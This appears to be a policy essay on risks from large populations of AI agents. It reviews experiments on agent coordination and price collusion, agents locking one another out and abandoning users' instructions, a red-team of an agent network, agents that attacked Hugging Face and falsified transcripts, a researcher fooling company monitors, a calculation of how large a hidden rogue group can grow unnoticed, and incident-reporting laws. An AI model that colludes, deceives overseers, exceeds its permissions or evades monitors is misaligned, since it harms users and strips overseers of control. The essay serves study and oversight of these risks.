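A conspiracy of any size would need its members to do different jobs. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tested whether agents would divide a task without discussing it. Each agent in a group picked a whole number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't see one another's choices and didn't know how many others there were. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

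Identical agents do badly at this game. Suppose the target is 200 and ten agents all choose 25. The total is 250, so they all drop to 15, which brings the total to 150. They can keep overshooting indefinitely unless some hold steady while others adjust. Human groups usually solve the game by settling into these roles.

Riedl ran 600 groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents, with 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the first, agents received only the rules. In the second, each agent also received a made-up personality with a name, an occupation and values. In the third, agents received personalities and an instruction to think about what the others might do. With only the rules, the differences between agents were mostly noise. Personalities made the differences more stable, and adding the instruction produced roles that persisted and complemented one another. Overall success did not differ significantly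 between the conditions, and a further analysis found only marginal evidence that the instruction helped indirectly.

Nobody assigned the agents roles, but stable roles appeared only when somebody had given the agents different identities. On one of Riedl's measures of group-level structure, only about 3.5% of the groups individually passed the usual significance test, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. His claim depends on the results pooled across groups and on several other checks, which do support it.

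Riedl varied group size, from 3 agents to 15, only in 7,150 preliminary runs. Each extra agent cut the odds of success by about 8%. At that rate, if groups of three succeeded 80% of the time, groups of 15 would succeed about 60% of the time. Agents that could talk to one another might do better, but the result is some evidence that being alike isn't enough for copies to coordinate well.

### Collusion, sabotage and truces

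Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a wider range of experiments by the company's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous behaviour in its models.

| Task | Agents in a group | Did size vary? |
|---|---|---|
| Building a computer game together | 10 to 80 | yes, with results for each size |
| Setting prices as rival sellers | 3 to 8 | yes, but with no comparison by size |
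| Carrying out conflicting instructions | 3 | no |
| Pooling facts to make a decision | 4 | no |
| Searching software for security holes | 45 | no |

In the game-building test, each group had 12 hours and a shared forum and code repository. As the groups grew from 10 agents to 80, the share of proposed changes that made it into the finished program fell, steeply for the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided this problem mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared code and got most of its changes accepted. Putting one agent in charge as chief executive made little difference. All the games were bad, even those from the better-coordinated groups.

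The pricing test bears more directly on whether amoral agents would cooperate, because each agent's instructions were to maximise its own profit. The sellers had conflicting interests, but they could all gain by colluding at the customers' expense. Given a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they still used the public listings to match one another's prices to the penny.

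Standard economic theory gives a reason to doubt that this would last in a much larger group. Suppose *n* sellers share a profit of 1 equally each round, and one can take nearly all of it once by undercutting the others, after which the agreement collapses. Each seller gains by keeping the agreement only if it values the next round at least 1 − 1/*n* as much as the present one. That is 67% for three sellers, 87.5% for eight and 99.9% for a thousand. Copies that expect one another to reason alike might cooperate anyway, but they don't always. In another of Anthropic's experiments, a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the players could talk, the agents all betrayed one another at the same time and all lost by it.

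In the test with conflicting instructions, three copies of one model had to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and none knew at first about the others. Each soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. They shut down one another's work, locked one another out and disguised their own programs. Across 120 runs per model, most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, though in some of these one agent had first locked the others out.

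Many of the truces look like good behaviour, since the agents apologised, cleaned up and asked a person to step in. But in several runs with Mythos 5, the agents arranged a contest between their versions, and the losers honoured the result by abandoning their users' instructions. This is the study's most worrying detail for the question of how the number of AI systems affects risk, because agents with incompatible goals made a bargain and kept it without involving their users. Three agents could do this easily, but the experiment does not show whether 300 could.

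Anthropic's experiments with groups of four agents show that groups can also fail to use what their members know. The agents had to choose between two options. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, but the facts that only one agent held favoured the right one when combined. A single agent given all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents were right about 85% of the time, but groups of other models were right only 17% to 36% of the time, worse than chance, because the agents gave in to what everyone already believed. AI systems that plotted together and reasoned this way might ignore the one member that had noticed people were watching.

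### A live network of more than a hundred agents

*notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, a commentary on Anthropic's study, points out that people deciding whom to trust think about reputation and the respect of their peers, which the models don't have to consider. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) gives some idea of what a reputation system might change. It describes a private platform with such a system, where more than 100 agents, each working for a person, had spent weeks posting, trading and voting on one another's contributions.

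The researchers got one agent to post a false accusation against another and nudged a few more to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which invented evidence. An agent that called the thread a witch hunt received more downvotes than upvotes, so the reputation system made the error worse. In a separate test, a single message led each of six agents to reveal private data and forward the message, which circulated for more than twelve minutes without further help.

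Some cooperation helped people. One agent wrote a statement about privacy that became a top post, and others later echoed its language when they refused attacks that had worked before, though nobody had told them to build a common defence. But Microsoft Research didn't compare platforms of different sizes or describe a control group, so the results don't show whether the accusation would have spread as easily among ten agents, or whether the attacks would have become less effective without the statement.

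Shapira's *Agents of Chaos* reports a smaller exercise of the same kind, in which twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had email accounts and control of computers. Its eleven case studies include unsafe practices spreading from one agent to another. The study was exploratory, and case studies can't establish how often such behavior occurs, only that it can.

### How much staged tests can tell

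Researchers encouraged or started much of this behaviour. Anthropic told its sellers to maximise profit, Riedl told some agents to think about the others, and Microsoft's researchers started every attack. The best response is to remove such influences and see what behaviour remains. Anthropic's sellers still matched prices without the private channel, which suggests that the channel wasn't the cause. In Riedl's experiment, stable roles mostly disappeared when the agents were given only the rules, so the prompt clearly mattered there.

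A related difficulty is that agents may be role-playing. Riedl's agents sometimes justified their choices by citing their invented characters' experience, and one mentioned herding cattle. An agent playing a part may stop behaving that way when the part changes. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) say in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that words such as "colluding" describe patterns of behaviour and their effects, and don't imply human-like intent. This is reasonable when only the effect matters, as it does for a customer who pays too much. It is less helpful for predicting a takeover, which would require agents to keep pursuing a goal through many changes of task and setting.

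Anthropic acknowledges that its agents were unusually alike. In one test, 18 of 30 chose the same name for a code branch. It expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all run on Claude models, but still to behave more alike than people would. It also says that a case from real use inspired the test with conflicting instructions. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* gives further real examples, including Anthropic agents that coordinated while pressing the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. These cases make it hard to dismiss the laboratory results as products of an artificial setup, but they are little evidence of how common such behaviour is.

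Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Microphysics*, argue that neither lists of failures nor observation of large groups can establish whether a danger appears only above a certain number of agents. They want researchers to specify how agents interact, change one condition at a time, and compare the results with agents in real use. A test of group size would vary the number of agents while keeping the model, the task and the information each agent receives the same. The studies of agreement show that this is difficult, because each agent in a larger group usually has more to read.

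None of these experiments offered agents a gain they could get only by uniting against people, so they are weak evidence about whether AI systems would revolt. An experiment that offered such a gain would have to deal with models that recognise tests, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes did before its release. A larger group could make this problem worse, because a single agent that realised the situation was staged could tell the rest. But recognising a test doesn't always make agents behave better. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were being tested, and they broke into the company's real systems because they were trying to satisfy an imagined scorer.

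## What governments can see of large and small AI populations

Researchers running an experiment can read everything their agents write, but governments cannot do this with the agents that companies run. Officials can see power stations, data centres and chip orders, and otherwise rely on news reports and what companies tell them. They can detect large populations from this evidence much more easily than small ones, so a small hidden group might do more harm than a large one that everybody was watching.

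### Hiding a thousand copies or a billion

On the central estimate made earlier, a thousand human-equivalent workers would need about 70 chips, which fit in nine ordinary servers in a back room. A million would need a data centre large enough for anyone with satellite photographs to find, but the photographs wouldn't show what the chips were doing. A billion would need so many power stations that nobody could build them in secret, and the chips would have to come from the few factories able to make them.

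Inside a large AI company, a much bigger group could escape notice. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If its usage records were wrong by 1%, the equivalent of about 17,400 H100s would be unaccounted for, enough for 250,000 workers. Outsiders know far less, since Epoch AI's 90% interval for OpenAI's total is almost a million H100-equivalents wide, enough for more than 13 million workers. A rogue population is therefore hard to see if it is small compared with the legitimate one around it, which is a point in favour of Karnofsky's cautious world with few AIs.

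Copies can also give themselves away by sending messages, using accounts and making mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each copy independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exposing its group on any given day. The chance that a group of *N* copies lasts 30 days unnoticed is then about *e*^(−0.0003*N*). If a group can do harm in proportion to its size, the expected harm depends on the number of copies multiplied by that chance:

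| Copies | Chance of lasting 30 days unnoticed | Copies × chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 97% | 97 |
| 1,000 | 74% | 741 |
| 3,333 | 37% | 1,226 |
| 10,000 | 5% | 498 |
| 100,000 | almost zero | almost zero |

The most dangerous group here has about 3,300 copies, and there is a 63% chance that somebody would discover it within the month. Groups that are almost certain to stay hidden are less dangerous because they are too small to do much. Halving each copy's chance of exposing the group would double the size at which a group is most dangerous.

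How dangerous a small hidden group is depends on the kind of harm. If a group could do nothing until it reached a critical population, the smallest groups would be harmless however well they hid. A group of 463, the critical size in Crawley and Tanaka's worked example, would have an 87% chance of staying hidden for a month. But one copy might be enough to help somebody make a biological weapon, so even a single hidden copy could be dangerous. The calculation assumes that copies make mistakes independently. If they all avoid the same mistakes, a large group could stay hidden for longer.

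### A known population with an unknown purpose

A large population might not need to hide, because people could know its size without knowing what it was doing. OpenAI started the agents that attacked Hugging Face, paid for their computers and stored their messages, but it took until 20 July to trace the attack to them.

*AI 2027* describes this problem on a larger scale. In the story, the leading company runs 200,000 copies of one model in March 2027. By September it is doing research with 300,000 copies of a more capable model, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. A few dozen officials know early in the year what the company's best model can do, and the president and his advisers later see an early version of its successor. The public first hears of the September model through a leak in October, after the company's own researchers have found signs that it is misaligned.

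This is fiction, but it illustrates a good reply. Secrecy matters most for a population growing without permission, because people would shut it down if they found it. It matters less for a takeover by AIs that people have deployed on purpose, as in the scenario Karnofsky expects by default, because those AIs only have to keep their plans secret.

The obvious way to discover the agents' plans is to read what they write, but they write an enormous amount. Anthropic's monitoring system analysed a billion decisions in August 2026, and a person who spent ten seconds on each would need about 1,500 working years. Companies therefore have to use AI to monitor the agents, and a monitor built on the same model as the agents may share their blind spots.

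Officials could use the number of copies to judge how much monitoring a company needs, and a sudden unexplained increase would be a reason to ask questions. But they couldn't tell from the number whether the agents are loyal.

### What METR found inside four companies

In May 2026 METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, the best outside evidence so far about small rogue deployments. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used them. According to the summary in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but could not have hidden one of significant scale from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company made stopping it a high priority.

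These conclusions fit the idea that small populations are easier to hide. But they are expert judgements, and METR's summary doesn't put numbers on "minimal" or "significant". The reassuring conclusion also depends on somebody starting an investigation, which a company has no reason to do until it suspects something.

METR based its judgement partly on the agents' abilities. The agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent, the abilities a hidden group would need most.

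The evidence on motive is mixed. Agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or appear to finish, the task. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. The July attack fits this pattern because those agents wanted to pass a test. A group with that motive might start a rogue deployment to get more computing power, but it would have little reason to keep it going for years.

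The companies' monitoring varied in quality but caught many instances of bad behaviour. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI, and managed to disable or fool the existing monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors had no access to the researcher's private notes and brainstorming. METR thinks they would have caught the researcher almost immediately with that access. Today's models do their hardest thinking in written text that a monitor can read, so they would find it very difficult to evade monitors this way.

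This protection would weaken if developers built models that could reason at length without writing anything down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, so its findings will soon be out of date. The findings cover early 2026, before the models involved in the July attack had shown how well they could work together.

### How long officials waited in 2026

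The agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, so an official who relied on public news would have learned of it five days after it began. OpenAI, which had the fullest records, traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, four days after the disclosure.

The delay was much longer in an Australian incident involving a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The access happened on 18 June, but the government did not hear of it until 10 September, 84 days later.

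Each delay has two parts, the time it takes someone to notice an incident and the time they then take to tell the government. Legal deadlines mostly shorten only the second part, because they start when the developer discovers the incident. A company that monitors its agents poorly can therefore meet a strict deadline and still report very late.

Two incidents are also too few to give a typical delay, and they are a biased sample because somebody eventually discovered both. Any incident that nobody has noticed, and whose delay is therefore still growing, is missing from the record.

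A delay matters more when the population can grow quickly. If a rogue population doubled every week, it would grow by about a third in 72 hours, more than fourfold in 15 days and about 4,000-fold in 84 days. If it didn't grow at all, as in July, the main harm from a delay would be the damage the existing agents did in the meantime. The agents at Hugging Face did their damage within three days, which is how long New York and Illinois give companies to report a serious incident.

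### What the laws count

None of the main American and European rules on advanced AI makes a company's duties depend on how many copies it runs. The three American state laws base these duties on the computation used to train a model and add heavier ones for companies with large revenues.

| Rule | What triggers the duties | Internal deployment | Status in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | training above 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | covered, through confidential summaries | in force |
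| New York, RAISE Act | the same | covered, through confidential summaries | signed and amended; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | the same | covered, through confidential summaries | signed; audits begin in 2028 |
| EU AI Act | training above 10^25 operations, or designation, which can take users into account | mostly exempt if purely internal | duties for general-purpose models in force since August 2025 |
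| White House accord | developing or deploying frontier models | monitoring during training and deployment | signed 29 September; voluntary |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets the training threshold at 10^26 operations, as do the laws in New York and Illinois. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed it now, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. These are counts of models, and a company has the same duties whether it runs ten copies of a model or ten million.

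Revenue roughly tracks the number of copies that customers use. At the $10 per million tokens that Epoch AI used for GPT-5, $500 million pays for 50 trillion tokens a year, or the work of about 50,000 human-equivalent workers. But revenue doesn't measure the copies a company runs for itself. A developer funded by investors rather than sales could run millions of those without counting as "large", so it would not have to provide summaries of the risks from internal use.

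The New York law has moved further from counting AI systems. An early version on the New York State Senate's website also covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains one model to reproduce what another can do. Distilled models are often smaller and cheaper to run, so somebody creating a very large population would choose them. The current version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, no longer has that clause, so it may not cover a distilled model that took less than 10^26 operations to train. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment also changed the test for which developers are large from compute to revenue.

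The EU comes closest to counting copies. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission can also designate other models as posing a systemic risk, and may consider how many business users and registered end-users each one has. The number of users is a poor measure of the number of copies, because one user may run a thousand agents. The Act's preamble exempts models that a company uses purely for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights.

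### Internal deployment and the duty to report

American states treat internal deployment more seriously. Under California's law, a large developer must explain publicly how it manages the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also review its safeguards before deciding to use a model "extensively" inside the company. That word is the closest the law comes to specifying a number of agents, and the law's definitions don't show whether 30,000 would count as extensive use.

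The developer also has to send the state a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In California the developer can choose the schedule, while in New York the state must agree to it. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), Illinois requires similar summaries. A developer could mention the number of agents in these summaries, but it doesn't have to.

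The states' definition of catastrophic risk is also hard to apply to large populations. It covers a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from "a single incident". Suppose a million copies each steal $2,000 from a different person. The thefts would total $2 billion, but lawyers could dispute whether they were one incident or a million.

Companies must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it in California, and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. All three states shorten this to 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It isn't clear that the July attack would qualify, since nobody died and the damage was far below $1 billion. The best argument for reporting it is that the agents falsified their own transcripts, since the laws cover models that deceive their developer to undermine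 its monitoring. But such deception counts only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to produce it. ExploitGym was designed to test hacking rather than deception, so the attack may meet the second condition. Whether it meets the first is a matter of judgement.

Earlier drafts of the laws would have required reports of more incidents. An analysis by the California State Assembly records that late amendments limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* reports that New York's original version could cover a model acting without a user's request, if this suggested that it might cause critical harm. That version would have fitted what happened in July better. One reason for the narrower wording is that agents exceed their instructions so often that a broad rule might overwhelm a small state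 office with reports. A rule that required a report once, say, 100 agents had joined in the same unauthorised activity would keep the number of reports manageable and still cover the attack on Hugging Face.

Timing also limits these laws. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the amended law on 27 March 2026, but the law applies only from January 2027. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*, the governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July. The attack on Hugging Face began five days later.

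Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that only Illinois requires annual independent audits. The pre-signing text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives auditors access to all the materials they reasonably need. But the auditors check whether the company complied with the law, and a company can comply fully without knowing how many agents it is running. The audits will help most if auditors ask for that number anyway.

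### The case for keeping the number secret

Companies have some good reasons for secrecy. Revealing which data centre holds a model and how the company guards it could help a thief steal it. Detailed descriptions of monitoring could also help future models evade it, because developers train models on published text. A rival could use the numbers of agents and chips to work out how efficiently a company runs its AI or how much of its computing goes to research. Companies might also look less hard for problems if they had to publish every one they found.

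California and New York give these concerns a lot of weight. Developers can redact trade secrets and sensitive security information from what they publish, though they must keep the full version for five years. Officials must limit access to reports about internal use, and the public can't obtain them through freedom of information requests. New York's officials may share the reports with other government bodies, which matters because a state financial regulator is unlikely to have many experts on rogue AI.

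The argument for secrecy is strong for security measures but fairly weak for a rough count of agents. Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed agent counts in 2026, and neither company seems to have suffered for it. If each developer had to report its internal agents to the nearest power of ten, rivals would learn very little, but officials could still see whether the number had gone from thousands to millions.

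Another compromise is to let independent investigators see private information and publish their conclusions without revealing it, as METR did at four companies. The July investigation showed the limits of this arrangement, because OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. But a published verdict from outsiders who have seen the evidence is much better than a company's unsupported word.

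Secrecy is harder to defend for the rules of a government review than for companies' answers, because publishing the questions would not reveal the answers. On 9 September, a coalition of groups asked President Trump to publish the voluntary federal framework for reviewing advanced models, which supports an executive order of 2 June (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Federal officials may already ask companies how many agents they run, but the public has no way to find out whether they do.

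Governments may also run large AI populations themselves. The state laws exclude lawful federal government activity from their definition of catastrophic risk, so a federal agency's AI agents could be the hardest to detect. Military secrecy is sometimes necessary, but in this case the people with the most power to inspect an AI population might also be the ones who don't want it inspected.

### Whether officials would act on what they saw

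The White House accord best shows what the federal government did once the incidents were public. OpenAI's president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September. They agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and report to a committee of the board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that companies should also make sure their models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. The accord came fairly quickly and addressed what had gone wrong in July.

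It is also a weak one. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary. The accord names no common auditor or testing method, and news accounts mention no duty to tell the government how many agents a company runs. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, writes that the message to the companies was to press ahead, sound optimistic and police themselves. The signatories did agree that the measures might eventually become law.

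Some of the companies best placed to notice a rogue population didn't sign the accord. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but didn't sign, and Oracle didn't sign either. Together with Google and Meta, these three companies own 71% of the world's AI computing power. An escaped AI renting servers under a false name would quite possibly rent from one of them.

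The state laws have more force, but the fines are small. California's maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million before the law passed. OpenAI's commitments for 2026 imply that it spends $1 million on computing about every ten minutes. New York can fine a company up to $3 million for a repeated violation. Companies may care more about embarrassment and lawsuits than about fines, but confidential reports cause little embarrassment.

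Employees could make up for some of this, since the people who run the servers are often the first to notice something odd. Illinois requires large developers to let staff report concerns anonymously and to send those who do monthly updates. California also protects employees who report serious dangers, but its legislators removed contractors from that protection. New York's law has no protection for whistleblowers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. That is a strange omission in a law meant to reveal what goes on inside AI companies, particularly because a small rogue deployment might leave no sign visible from outside.

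If METR was right about early 2026, a company that tried hard could have shut down any rogue deployment its agents had started, so noticing one was harder than stopping it. But officials can also notice a danger and decide to live with it. In both endings of *AI 2027*, a committee of officials and company leaders learns of the evidence against the 300,000 copies. The committee slows down in one ending, but in the other it keeps the copies working because it fears losing a race with China.
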